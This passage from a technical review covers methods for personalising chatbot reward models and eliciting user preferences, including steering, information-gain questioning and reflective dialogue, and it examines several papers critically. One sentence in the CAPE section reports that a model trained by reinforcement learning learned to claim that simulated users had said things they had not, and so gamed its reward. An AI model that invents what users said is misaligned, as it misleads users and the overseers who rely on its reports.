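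Later tests showed less benefit. Cai and colleagues combined the personas with a fine-tuned reward model and got 64.5% for new users on PRISM, compared with 64.2% for a pooled model. On Reddit summaries, Xu and colleagues found the method no better than an off-the-shelf reward model with no information about the user.

### Prior knowledge and demographic stereotypes

A language model can use connections from its training text that no rater's judgements contain. If Dina picks an answer that mentions interest-free ways to buy a house, the model may recognise that some people avoid interest for religious reasons and mention similar options when she asks about savings accounts. But it might also guess her religion and then make assumptions about her diet or politics, which her choice did not reveal.

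Such a guess acts like a starting probability, and a few judgements may not be enough to correct it. Suppose a model assumes that 90% of people over 65 prefer the simpler of two explanations. Frank is 70 and likes detail. If people choose their preferred kind 88% of the time, then after Frank picks a detailed explanation, the model will still estimate a 55% chance that he prefers simple ones. A second such choice lowers this to 14%. If the model had started from 60%, one choice would have lowered it to 17%.

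Synthetic training data can build in these assumptions. Singh and colleagues had a model suggest different viewpoints to get varied answers about learning to cook. They describe an online video as better suited to someone younger and comfortable with technology, and a recipe book or a class as perhaps better for older people. A model trained on such choices will learn that age predicts the preference, even if it doesn't among real users. The 68% win rate in the human study is an average, so it cannot show whether people who don't fit the pattern for their age or gender got worse answers. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that personalisation could reinforce users' biases, and they kept political and value-laden questions out of their experiments.

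Demographic details were weak evidence of what people would choose in Ryan and colleagues' test. They raised the accuracy of the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, from 51.7% to 55.0% on PRISM, but made no clear difference to the largest. The largest model gained more than three points from examples of the user's own choices. These figures do not measure stereotyping directly, because a model could raise its average accuracy by treating everyone as typical of their group while making more mistakes about people who are not. Members of one community may agree very little, as the judgements of reclaimed slurs showed.

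### Steering towards the views in a group

*Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2025) tests two ways to bring different perspectives into a model without retraining it. The aim is to represent the spread of views in a group, not to personalise a model for one user. A perspective may be a legal expert's comments, a definition of hate speech or the outlook of an online community.

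Steering changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The researchers run the model twice on each of 50 samples, once with written feedback from one perspective in the prompt and once without. A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, encodes the activations from both runs as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The average difference between the two encoded runs is the steering vector for that perspective. For each new case, the method adds this vector to the encoded activations, so nobody needs to write feedback on that case.

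Pluralistic decoding instead uses written feedback on every case and combines the perspectives as the model picks its next word. For each perspective, it calculates

(1 + α) × ln p(word, with feedback) − α × ln p(word, without feedback),

with α set to 0.2. This exaggerates whatever the feedback changed. If "Yes" and "No" are the only options and feedback raises the chance of "Yes" from 40% to 60%, the formula gives 64%. The method then adds up the results, multiplying each by the entropy of that perspective's probabilities. Luo and colleagues intend the method to strengthen minority views, but the entropy weighting can work against a firm one. With two options and no opinion either way before feedback, a perspective that is 99% sure of its answer moves the total only about a third as much as one that is 90% sure.

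They tested both on Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. In GlobalOpinionQA, the model predicts how people in a given country answered survey questions. The score is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the predicted and actual answers, which is zero for a perfect match. The feedback for this task came from language models, not from people in those countries. In the legal tasks, the model judges whether a post breaks a hate speech policy and whether a claim is legally harmful misinformation. The score, from 0 to 100, is F1 for the "Yes" cases, which combines the share of the model's "Yes" answers that are right with the share of actual "Yes" cases the model finds. The feedback came from legal annotators' comments, though only about 39 of the 50 samples had any.

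| | Survey distance (lower is better): Llama / Gemma | Hate speech F1: Llama / Gemma | Misinformation F1: Llama / Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.345 / 0.414 | 15.3 / 36.8 | 16.1 / 12.6 |
| Three examples in the prompt | 0.347 / 0.290 | 33.0 / 46.3 | 7.4 / 5.1 |
| Steering with 50 samples | 0.291 / 0.289 | 30.4 / 21.4 | 16.9 / 17.8 |
| Full feedback and pluralistic decoding | 0.245 / 0.239 | 23.7 / 77.7 | 18.7 / 18.9 |

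Steering made Gemma much worse at detecting hate speech, although Luo and colleagues describe it as a consistent improvement. On that task, putting three examples in the prompt worked better than steering for both models. On the survey questions, steering brought both models closer to the real spread of answers, though not as close as full feedback did. Combining steering with pluralistic decoding had no clear benefit and sometimes made the results worse. The researchers suspect that steering pushes the activations too far from those the model learned to process, and report that it produced more nonsensical output.

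The vectors captured some differences between perspectives. With Llama, the vector for the narrowest definition of hate speech, advocating genocide, led to the most "No" answers, as it should. The vectors for the other legal definitions gave results much closer to one another. The best layer to change varied with the task, model and perspective, so a developer would need extra labelled cases to find it.

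### Labels, computation and correction

The methods differ more in what they require from users and computers than in their accuracy on real people's choices:

| Method | Labels in the tests | Computation for each user | What the user could read or correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Reward Modeling | About three conversations, or 50 comparisons | One gradient step on two weights | Only the original labels |
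| PerSPL | 9 to 50 comparisons | Fitting a few weights and guessing labels for up to 1,000 answers per round | Only the original labels |
| Choices in the prompt | Four or eight in one of the tests | Rereading the choices with every question | The choices, and the description if the model writes one |
| Induced personas | 5 to 15 comparisons | About 20 trials of several model calls each, then a longer prompt | The persona and the examples |
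| Steering | 50 samples per perspective | 100 runs to build a vector, then an addition at each use | The written feedback, but not the vector |

Pluralistic decoding takes more computation to use than steering. For every word, the model must run once for each perspective and once without feedback, so five perspectives require six runs instead of one. Both methods suit individual users less well than a moderation team, which could collect the feedback from a few experts.

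Amir can check a written profile. If it wrongly describes him as new to mortgages, he can correct it in a sentence, whereas two weights in a reward model would mean nothing to him. He could also notice a stereotype that an accuracy score would not reveal. But a correction helps only if the model's predictions depend on the profile. In Ryan and colleagues' Arena test with the larger model, adding the persona to the examples made no difference to accuracy, so correcting the persona might change very little if the old examples stayed in the prompt. A profile also contains the model's guesses about a user's reasons, while a transcript of a dialogue can record the reasons the user gave.

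## Choosing which question to ask next

Amir voted on three pairs of answers he happened to see, and three other pairs might have revealed much more about him. In active elicitation, the system chooses the questions. It starts with a belief about the user, meaning a probability for each kind of person the user might be. It scores candidate questions by how much an answer should improve that belief, asks the highest-scoring one, updates the belief with Bayes' rule and repeats. It stops when no remaining question is worth the user's time.

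### Expected information gain

The usual score is expected information gain, the amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty about the user on average. Shannon entropy measures this uncertainty in bits, as H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the p's are the probabilities of the different possibilities. Three equally likely types of user have an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and a type known for certain has an entropy of zero. The expected information gain of a question Q is

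EIG(Q) = H(user) − average over answers of H(user | answer).

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, who study robots that learn what people want from them, rewrite the same quantity as

EIG(Q) = H(answer) − average over users of H(answer | user).

This version takes the uncertainty about the user's answer and subtracts the part that would remain even with exact knowledge of who was answering. It is also quicker to compute, because it needs only predictions from the current belief. With 1,000 candidate questions and two possible answers to each, the original version requires 2,000 trial updates of the belief. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) describes the best question as the one for which the plausible settings of the model differ most in their predictions.

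This example uses the three types of user from earlier, whose weights on ease of reading and completeness are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Amir has not voted on anything yet, and the table shows five questions the system could ask him.

| How A differs from B | Chance that each type picks A | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 easier, 1 less complete | 88%, 12%, 50% | 1.00 | 0.32 |
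| 0.1 easier, 0.1 less complete | 55%, 45%, 50% | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| 1 easier, equally complete | 88%, 50%, 73% | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| 1 easier, 1 more complete | 88%, 88%, 88% | 0.53 | 0 |
| Identical | 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 0 |

For the question in the top row, the system gives each answer a 50% chance, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing Amir's type would leave 0.53 bits for each of the two types that care about one quality, and 1 bit for the type that values both equally. The average over the three types is 0.68 bits, so the question is worth 0.32 bits. The pair of mortgage answers was a question of this kind. A question that raises both features is worth nothing, because all three types would answer it the same way.

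A greedy method, which chooses the best question one at a time, can miss a sequence that works better as a whole. Bıyık and colleagues prove that asking three times as many questions greedily gathers at least 95% as much information as the best possible sequence. *GUIDE* (2026), a system that helps people choose among alternatives, can also look ahead by checking whether a question would make a more informative follow-up possible.

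### Uncertainty sampling and hard questions

Uncertainty sampling selects the question whose answer is hardest to predict. It uses the third column of the table but not the fourth, so it rates a choice between two identical answers as highly as one that requires trading ease against completeness.

Collecting more answers does not fix this flaw. Suppose Amir does value both qualities equally, and after many answers the system has estimated this with almost no uncertainty. It still cannot predict which side of an even trade he will pick, because he is indifferent. Uncertainty sampling therefore keeps asking him about such trades, even as their expected information gain falls towards zero. The two methods agree only when the user's answers to all the questions would be equally noisy.

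Bıyık and colleagues found the same problem in volume removal, a popular method in robotics that selects questions to rule out as many wrong hypotheses as possible. They prove that a question with identical options gets the highest possible score. With two options, volume removal ranks questions exactly as uncertainty sampling does. A robot that considers all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely might ask whether someone prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which splits the range in half but is nearly impossible to answer. Information gain favours questions whose answers the robot cannot predict but the person can give with confidence.

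In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), each participant answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by information gain. The robots learned faster from the information gain questions, and simulated users gave fewer wrong answers to those questions, especially early on. *Just Sort It!* (2015) reports that a form of uncertainty sampling did extremely poorly on GIFGIF, a dataset of comparisons made by people. The method compared items next to each other in the current ranking, which are often so close that the answers are mostly noise.

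### When to stop asking

Questions take time and attention, so Bıyık and colleagues score each question by its information gain minus a penalty. The penalty can reflect how long an answer takes, how many similar questions the person has already seen or how hard the question is to understand. They prove that a system using this score should stop exactly when every remaining question scores below zero.

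Suppose the system asks a question only if it is worth more than 0.1 bits, and can choose only from the kinds of question in the table. If Amir picks the easier answer every time, three even trades are worth 0.32, 0.20 and 0.12 bits in turn. A fourth would be worth 0.08, so the system stops after three, when the probability that he cares only about ease of reading is 84%. If his second answer had contradicted his first, the third question would have been worth 0.22 bits instead of 0.12, and the system would probably have asked more questions.

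Information gain, measured in bits, is an imperfect way to value a question because it counts anything learned about the user, whether or not it affects what the chatbot does. If the chatbot would write the same answer for two types of user, telling them apart helps neither of them.

Fatigue also makes later answers less informative. If Amir is tired and picks at random half the time, the first even trade yields 0.07 bits instead of 0.32. A system that ignores this will treat his random answers as reliable and may stop asking questions too early, with high confidence in a wrong conclusion.

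### Asking which features mattered

A choice between two options gives at most 1 bit of information. Barreto and colleagues' simulation had 8,192 possible users, or 13 bits of uncertainty if all were equally likely. Identifying a user therefore takes at least 13 choices if the user never errs, and at least 28 if they pick their favourite 88% of the time. A system can learn more from each question by asking for more than a choice between two options.

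Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also ask people which features mattered. If someone prefers one mushroom to another and mentions only its colour, the method assumes that the other features made no difference. It then creates new comparisons by swapping those other features between the mushrooms while keeping the person's choice. With six features and one mentioned, a single answer can generate 31 more comparisons. But if the person forgot to mention that smell mattered, the mistake affects many of them.

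In simulations with mushrooms, this approach needed fewer comparisons to learn accurate rewards than learning from choices alone, and its advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better in a flight-booking task in which GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from people's own descriptions of what they wanted, such as few but long stops.

Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people, assigned 12 to each of three kinds of question, and asked each person 30 questions. One group only chose between mushrooms, another also compared them feature by feature, and a third did both and described which features mattered. The descriptions again produced better reward models. However, the researchers gave participants scoring rules to apply, so the study shows that people can explain a preference they were given, which may be easier than explaining their own.

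The results on effort are harder to interpret. People who compared features as well as making choices found it harder to describe their preferences, felt more frustrated and took longer than people who only made choices. The group that also added descriptions had the most to do, but showed no clear increase on any of the three measures. With 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real increase.

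A system can also ask about the features directly. If Amir could reliably say whether ease or completeness matters more to him, or that they matter equally, his answer would identify his type. That would be a gain of 1.58 bits, five times as much as the even trade. *GUIDE* includes such direct comparisons and uses a Bradley–Terry formula to turn the answers into changes in the ratio of the weights.

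### Questions written by a language model

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 write the questions, an approach they called generative active task elicitation, or GATE. The model read the conversation so far and wrote a concrete example for the user to judge, a yes-or-no question, or an open question. They instructed it to ask something informative and easy to answer, rather than having it calculate information gain.

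The researchers recruited 388 people, with 20 to 30 for each combination of method and topic. The topics were which articles a person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. After a session of up to five minutes, GPT-4 used the transcript to predict the person's answers to new cases. The researchers scored each method on both how quickly its predictions improved and how good they became. This is fairer than counting questions if open questions take longer to answer than yes-or-no ones.

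GATE's questions led to better predictions than a paragraph written by the user in six of ten comparisons, or seven when speed counted. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph in every subject, though the study was too small to confirm this for moral reasoning. For articles, open questions worked significantly better than having users label existing examples. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing the paragraph, and often less so.

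People's statements about themselves can be wrong or incomplete. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". *GUIDE* looks for such contradictions, where a highly ranked option breaks a rule the user has stated, and asks the user about them. When the user has no settled view, a reflective dialogue may be more useful than another question.

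Later systems add training or explicit probabilities to GATE's simple prompting. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes STaR-GATE, which teaches a model to seek more information when a task is ambiguous, and a separate framework that chooses questions through Bayesian optimisation. *TO-GATE* (2025) trains a model on contrasting examples to avoid ineffective questions, and adds a component that summarises the conversation. GPT-4 generated TO-GATE's data, and the paper acknowledges that real people may behave differently. *GUIDE* uses free-text statements to update the same probabilities that its structured questions update, so the system can use open answers to decide what to ask next.

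A model that writes its own questions does not always ask useful ones. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, cite an evaluation in which 29% of leading models' attempts to learn a user's preferences led to answers that suited the user less well than a generic answer. Models also differ in the information they ask for. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) simulates how these tendencies shape a series of questions, and notes that the information a model prioritizes may not be what others value.

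### Using other people's answers to choose

CAPE, a system by Bose and colleagues, learns from earlier users which preferences tend to go together, such as wanting detailed explanations and wanting worked examples. It asks each new user five questions, chosen by expected information gain, and then predicts the user's other preferences.

The researchers tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems, with 100 problems in each area and 50 simulated users per problem. It considered 15 possible preferences, of which a user typically cared about two to four. For a user who cares about three, five randomly chosen questions would cover only one of those preferences on average. CAPE's answers matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions, and it needed 2.5 to more than 15 times fewer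 interactions. When two users answered the same question differently, CAPE changed its next question 39–62% of the time, compared with 0–28% for the trained model.

Most of this gain came from what CAPE had learned about earlier users. Choosing the questions adaptively saved about one question per conversation, which matters when the limit is five but is a small part of the difference between the systems. The simulated users also gave minimal answers and volunteered nothing. When they were more talkative, the model trained by reinforcement learning learned to claim they had said things earlier that they had not, and the simulator responded as if the claims were true.

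In *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025) group similar users before choosing any questions. They link two users only if their estimated weights are close enough after allowing for error in both estimates. They then pool the linked users' comparisons and ask the new user about whatever the pool covers least. Suppose the pool has 100 useful comparisons on each of nine features but only five on the tenth. Ten questions about the tenth feature would triple the evidence on it, while ten spread evenly across all the features would add only one comparison to those five. The choice of questions depends on which pairs people have already judged, not on their answers, so a developer could prepare the whole list for a new user in advance.

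The researchers tested this on 40 simulated users in eight groups and on 42 people who had each compared more than 1,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They started with a fifth of the data and added 500 chosen questions. Compared with adding random questions, this reduced the remaining shortfall in reward by 57.5% on the Reddit data and by 18.0% with the simulated users. Few people would answer 500 questions, so the result applies better to paid annotators than to visitors like Amir.

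Poddar and colleagues also choose a whole set of questions before asking any, picking the set that should reveal the most about the user vector. The chosen questions worked as well as twice as many unselected ones, but only in simulated control tasks, such as steering a robot to a user's preferred location.

### When random questions do about as well

In tests with simulated users, Li and colleagues found no significant difference between random selection, uncertainty sampling and choosing varied examples. They cite a similar result from Katerina Margatina and colleagues. Gopalakrishnan and Soni (2020) report in *Let Me At Least Learn What You Really Like* that random sampling "does quite well too", though their two active methods did noticeably better.

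Their experiment helps to show why. It simulated a user who cared about roughly 20 of 200 features, gave noisy ratings and said which features they liked or disliked. Random questions cover common features more often, and these matter most for later predictions. Random selection fell further behind as the number of features grew and fewer of them mattered, because more of its questions were wasted. The researchers' own method favoured items that the user was likely to love or hate, since a developer most needs to predict those accurately. It did only modestly better than uncertainty sampling, averaged over 30 trials.

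Noisy answers also reduce the benefit of choosing questions carefully. *Just Sort It!* reports larger gains from adaptive selection when answers are less noisy, and *ActiveDPO* (2025) predicts that different active methods will perform similarly on very noisy data. The value of a question can depend on the chatbot. In *ActiveDPO*'s tests, the set of comparisons that worked best for one version of a small model worked worst for another.

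The case for active selection is weaker when training a shared chatbot than when learning about one person. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) finds little or no benefit over random sampling in online DPO, in which people or a reward model judge the chatbot's latest answers as training proceeds. It attributes this to the variety of answers the chatbot already produces and to how much modern models learn before this stage. The tests covered one selection strategy and models with up to 7 billion parameters, so a better strategy or a larger model might give a different result.

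### A wrong starting belief

The system values a question using its current beliefs about the user, so a stereotype can make it undervalue the very question that would correct it. Frank, for example, is 70 and likes detailed explanations. If the system considers it equally likely that he prefers simple or detailed ones, asking him to choose between them is worth 0.47 bits. If it assumes that 90% of people his age prefer simple ones, the same question is worth only 0.19 bits. The system may then ask about something else first, or stop before asking this question.

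The problem is worse for Carla, who wants terse technical notes, because her type isn't on the system's list. In an even trade between ease and completeness, her weights of −1 on both cancel out, so she picks each answer half the time, just as someone with weights of (1, 1) would. If the system can choose only from the questions in the table, it will keep choosing even trades, because they always have the highest expected information gain. After ten of them, with five answers each way, it will assign a 97% probability to weights of (1, 1), the exact opposite of hers, and further questions will have almost no expected information gain.

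The mistake would show up if the system asked Carla to choose between two answers, one both easier and more complete than the other. Carla usually rejects the easier, more complete answer, while every type on the system's list usually picks it. The system gives this question a value of zero and never asks it. A developer who mixed in a few random questions would probably ask it eventually. If Carla rejected such an answer three times in a row, the developer would have good reason to doubt the list, because the system would have given that a probability of about 0.2%.

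## Dialogues that help people work out what they value

Choosing questions by expected information gain assumes that the user already has preferences, which the answers reveal. Many psychologists doubt this. In the title of a 1991 article, Baruch Fischhoff asks whether there is "anything in there" to elicit. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, argues that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it. Three decades of research on this idea, collected in Lichtenstein and Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (2006), suggests that people build preferences from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones.

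Much of the evidence comes from preference reversals. Many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. If people looked up a stored ranking, choosing and pricing would put the bets in the same order. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if the order depends on the method.

*Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, 2006) describes people as working out specific preferences from more basic values, using cues that may be helpful, irrelevant or manipulative. For example, Amir may value his time and want to understand his mortgage, but not have considered whether an explanation should include a table of repayments. If the voting form asks which answer is "clearer", he may think about sentence length and pick A, but if it asks which is "more useful", he may think about the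 table and pick B. A reward model trained on his vote would partly learn the effect of the form's wording. Asking him again with the same wording might not expose the problem, because he could give the same answer.

### Unsettled answers in AI feedback

Some people who rate chatbots give very different scores to the same exchange. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked in the PRISM dataset for people who had rated an identical exchange more than once. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54.

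The researchers call the first case a non-attitude, because the person had no real preference to report. They call the second a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive depending on what the person was thinking about. Of 44 such cases, they classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These counts don't show how common either problem is, because the researchers selected cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points and separated the two categories largely by judging whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about.

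The wording of a prompt can also change how people rate it. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues took three pairs of prompts, each pair with the same meaning, and compared each person's ratings within each pair. The two ratings differed by no more than 15 points in 71% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a paraphrase of it.

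Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters also gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average. This could partly be a side effect of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Quick labels still have some value. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a developer can reasonably use. They worry about answers that reflect no preference, or that depend on things a model should not learn, such as the order of the options. They recommend excluding the first kind or giving it less weight, and improving the questions to address the second.

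Asking people for their reasons does not guarantee a settled view. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants missed the swap in 91% of these 200 trials. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

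The experiment shows that people can give a convincing reason for a choice they never made, which is a problem for any method that learns from explanations. The 91% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong, because nobody swaps the responses in ordinary labelling. The participants had also just read two unfamiliar texts, and the page had no "A" or "B" to remind them which they had picked. Some of their explanations referred to the original choice, so they may have remembered more than they reported.

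### Turning a conversation into a reward model

One of Wu's proposed remedies is to have people state their criteria before they commit to a choice. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, had already introduced a system that helps people work out their criteria, called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment. The 2025 paper by Blair and colleagues, which included the study of "respectful" behaviour described earlier, reports the same experiments. The user names a value, such as respect, and the dialogue proceeds as follows:

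1. The system starts with more than 1,000 recorded episodes of an agent's behaviour. It converts each one into numbers, such as the position of every agent and apple at each step, and groups similar episodes into clusters. It then shows the user the episode nearest the centre of each cluster, so that a few examples cover a wide range of behaviour.
2. For each example, the user writes one to three sentences about whether the agent behaves respectfully and why.
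3. A language model reads the explanations alongside a text version of the episodes. It guesses which criteria the user is applying and suggests others. If the user objected when the agent entered someone else's orchard, the model might suggest also considering whether it picks up garbage or takes other agents' apples.
4. The user says whether the guess is right and whether the other criteria matter. A user who has had a change of mind can go back and explain the first examples again.
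5. The model predicts labels for a second set of episodes and asks about the one it is least sure of, a form of uncertainty sampling. If it gives "respectful" a probability of p and "disrespectful" a probability of q, its uncertainty is 1 − |p − q|. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.90, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.02. The system adds the user's answer to the transcript and repeats this step until the highest uncertainty falls below a threshold.
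6. The transcript then serves as the reward model. To score a new episode, the language model reads a description of the environment, the whole conversation and the episode. It gives a reward of 1 if "respectful" is more probable than "disrespectful", and 0 otherwise.

The model's weights never change, so all its information about the user is in a transcript that the user can read. The transcript can also contain rules that would be hard to learn from a few labels. Some participants thought it was acceptable for an agent to enter another agent's orchard if the other agent had entered its orchard first. Others cared whether the agent picked up garbage before it picked apples. The model can apply such rules because its input includes the whole episode, not just the final positions.

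### Respectful agents and driving dilemmas

The 21 people in the first study discussed respectful behaviour in the apple-picking world. In the second study, nine people discussed what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do when staying on course would harm some people or animals and swerving would harm others. To keep sessions short, the researchers let participants return to the first examples only once and allowed only one round of questions about uncertain cases.

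After the dialogue, each participant labelled 50 more cases. The researchers used 20 of these to test every method and up to 30 to train small neural networks for comparison. They also tested the language model with the participant's explanations but without the reflective exchange in steps 3 and 4. The table shows accuracy on the test cases (balanced accuracy in the first study) and the average time each method would take a participant. The times for 30 labels are based on how fast participants labelled the 50 cases.

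| | Respectful behaviour (21 people) | Driving dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 68% with 4 examples, 16 minutes | 65% with 6 examples, 18 minutes |
| Explanations without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| One network per person | 59% with 30 labels, 8 minutes | 79% with 30 labels, 7 minutes |
| One network for everyone | 48% with 30 labels each, 8 minutes | 77% with 30 labels each, 7 minutes |

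The full dialogue did better than explanations alone in both studies. The gain was nine percentage points for respect, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 13. For driving it was 12 points, but with only nine participants the interval ran from 4 to 27.

The two papers differ on what the comparison left out. According to the 2025 paper, the version without reflection still used examples chosen for uncertainty as well as those from the clusters, so it lacked only the reflective exchange. According to the 2024 paper, that version used only the explanations from the opening stage. If the 2024 account is right, some of the gain may have come from an extra explained example rather than from reflection.

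The networks did much better on driving, probably because their task was easier. Each driving network received 26 numbers describing how the two outcomes differed, such as how many people each would harm and whether they were crossing legally. Eight of the nine participants said they considered the number of casualties, and eight said they considered traffic rules, so the input already contained most of what mattered to them. In the apple-picking study, the networks had to learn each person's criteria from the positions of agents and objects at every step.

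When the researchers gave the networks images of the driving dilemmas instead, accuracy was 67% with one network per person and 77% with one network for everyone. The dialogue's accuracy was 65%, so it still did not beat either. Yet a figure caption in the 2024 version states that the dialogue consistently outperforms the other approaches, which can be true only when the networks have fewer than 30 labels.

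The study of respect may also understate what 30 labels can do, because Blair and colleagues did not put them in the language model's prompt, where the model could have combined them with what it had already learned about respectful behaviour.

### Counting minutes as well as examples

Blair and colleagues say their method is more sample-efficient than ordinary supervised learning, meaning it needs fewer examples. But explaining an example takes longer than labelling one. In the study of respect, participants spent an average of 15 minutes 57 seconds on the dialogue and 13 minutes 37 seconds on all 50 labels, or about 16 seconds per label. The dialogue used about an eighth as many examples as the networks but took about twice as long as giving 30 labels would.

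For respect, the extra eight minutes raised accuracy from 59% to 68%. That could be worthwhile, but it doesn't show that dialogue makes better use of a person's time. A participant could have given about 59 labels in the same 16 minutes, and the study doesn't show how accurate a network would be with that many.

For driving, the dialogue was more efficient only in that it needed fewer examples. It took 18 minutes 28 seconds, compared with about seven minutes to label 30 examples, and was 14 points less accurate than a network trained on one person's labels. A network trained on pooled labels did nearly as well as the individual ones, so a new user with similar views might not need to label anything.

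These estimates probably make labelling look faster than it would be on its own. Participants labelled the cases after the dialogue, when they already knew the environment and had thought about their criteria. If someone starting fresh took twice as long per label, 30 labels would take about as long as the dialogue on respect, but still four minutes less than the dialogue on driving.

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared labelling examples, writing rules, and writing instructions for a language model as ways to build a personal filter for YouTube comments. In the study, 37 non-programmers tried all three methods, with up to 15 minutes for each. Written instructions generally produced filters more quickly, and those filters were better, mainly because they caught more of the unwanted comments.

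However, participants found labelling easiest when they had an intuition about what they wanted but could not define it. They also struggled to teach the language model their finer preferences, and its performance often stopped improving within five minutes. A reflective dialogue might then help by suggesting distinctions the person had not put into words, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

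### Did the system suggest the answers?

The full dialogue may have been more accurate because it captured people's views better, or because it changed those views. In interviews after the study of respect, five participants said that the system's guesses and suggestions had made them reconsider their definition. Two of them started to think about respect in new ways, and another two used the suggestions to narrow their criteria.

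These effects are hard to separate because participants labelled the test cases only after the dialogue. If a suggestion changed someone's definition, the labels would follow the new definition, while the explanations from before the reflection would describe the old one. The version without reflection could then be less accurate even if it had captured the original definition correctly.

To estimate this effect roughly, suppose a model predicts 68% of a person's labels correctly under the old definition, and the dialogue then changes a quarter of those labels at random. The model's accuracy on the new labels would be 0.68 × 0.75 + 0.32 × 0.25, or 59%. If this happened to everyone, it would explain the whole nine-point gain. But only seven of the 21 participants revised their first explanations. If only those seven changed their definitions, and each changed a quarter of their labels, the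 average loss would be three points. Changed definitions could therefore explain part of the gain but probably not all of it.

The driving study also suggests that better communication played a part. Only one of the nine participants revised their explanations, yet the dialogue still did better than the version without reflection. Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps people express their views even when those views stay the same, but the evidence is weak because the study had so few participants.

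Showing annotators a model's suggestions can raise the model's measured accuracy without improving the model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 people assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations. Some saw labels suggested by a language model, which they were free to reject, but they adopted enough of them to change the overall distribution of labels. The language model scored higher when these labels were treated as the correct answers than when labels from people who saw no suggestions were used.

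People who saw suggestions generally felt more confident but did not work faster. On the main dataset, people who saw GPT-4's suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for those who saw none, but the first group also had to rate the suggestions. They failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the others, so carelessness is unlikely to explain why they agreed with the model. In the reflective dialogue, the model suggests criteria instead of labels, which leaves people more to decide. But the dialogue carries a similar risk, because people who adopt the model's criteria may become easier for it to predict.

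The model's guesses about a person's criteria could also mislead that person. If the guess is that Beth cares most about whether the agent stays in its own orchard, she may agree and give a reason, even if something else guided her choices. The people in Wu's experiment gave reasons for choices they had not made. Beth has even less to check the guess against than they did, because she may never have stated her criteria before.

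### The case for reflection

Defenders of reflection can reply that people may have had no settled definition for the system to distort. If people construct preferences when asked, something has to influence them, and a quick label may depend on which scene came first. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, compare the people who run such interviews to architects, who help a person build a view they can defend, rather than archaeologists, who uncover one that already exists. On this view, a good dialogue will influence people, and should do so by giving them relevant considerations and time to weigh them.

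Older research gives this reply some support. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, studied values that people said they would never trade away, such as protecting old-growth forests whatever the economic gain. Asking people to think of counterexamples had some effect on these values, so even a firmly stated view may leave out something that matters to the person.

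*Eliciting public values for complex policy decisions* describes two forums in which members of the West German public discussed long-term energy policy. The values they expressed informally often conflicted with those from a structured procedure that scored policies on several criteria. Participants were eager to resolve the inconsistencies, which suggests they did not regard their first answers as final.

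These findings show that people revise their views when they reflect, and that some want to, but not that a language model's suggestions lead to better views. A model that offers thousands of users the same few criteria could also make their definitions more alike, and repeated use might strengthen the effect. This mostly didn't happen in the study of respect, where only two participants ended up using the same set of criteria. But the study had no group without suggestions, so it can't show whether people would have differed more on their own.

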